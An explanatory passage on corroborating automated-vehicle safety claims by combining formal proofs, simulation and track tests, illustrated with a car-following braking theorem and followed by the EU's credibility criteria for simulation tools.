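*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes combining proofs, simulations and physical tests. Physical tests are the most realistic but cover the fewest cases. The paper uses "corroborate" in the philosopher Karl Popper's strict sense, in which evidence supports a claim when someone has seriously tried to refute it and failed.

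Their example is a road junction, but the idea also works for car-following. In the earlier example of the two-car theorem, both cars travel at 25 m/s, and any gap above 39.1 m is enough to prevent a collision if the ego vehicle can immediately brake at 4 m/s² and the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

A tester can try to refute this in a simulator by starting with a gap of 39.5 m and making the lead vehicle brake at 8 m/s². If the following car crashes even though its controller obeys the theorem's conditions, the theorem doesn't describe the simulated car, perhaps because the car's brakes take time to build up force.

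A track test can then check both the simulator and the theorem. Braking at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 78 m to stop from 25 m/s. If the real car needs 90 m, it is braking at only about 3.5 m/s², and the required gap rises from 39 m to 51 m.

The theorem can also expose errors in the simulator. Prebet and colleagues found simulated crashes that their theorem ruled out, and traced them to the simulator's coarse time steps.

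Passing a test gives a claim little support if the test was unlikely to refute it. For example, a simulation that starts with a gap of 100 m would hardly test the theorem. Schwammberger and colleagues therefore suggest testing at the limits of a proof's assumptions and starting conditions, and in situations where two rules conflict. In car-following, this happens when the ego vehicle has to brake for the lead vehicle while another car is close behind.

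The proof and the simulator should also take their braking rates from separate sources, for the same reason that a monitor should be independent of the controller it checks. The proposal is still untested as a whole, because the 2022 paper describes a plan and leaves physical tests for later work.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

Regulators already require some of this evidence. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles ask manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible in five respects:

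- capability: what the tools can simulate, and the risks of relying on them
- accuracy: how well they reproduce real data
- correctness: whether their data and algorithms are sound
- usability: what training and experience their users need
- fitness for purpose: whether they suit the vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

The manufacturer has to document the simulation tools' assumptions and limits, check the code and its numerical errors, find out which inputs affect the results most, and compare simulated results with physical tests. The UN's June 2026 regulations also set credibility criteria.

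A manufacturer could compare recorded and simulated braking at several speeds, on dry and wet roads, and report how much the final gap differs. The acceptable difference depends on the verdict's margin. A simulator that predicts the final gap to within 1 m is accurate enough to support a pass with 8.4 m to spare, but not one with 0.6 m to spare.
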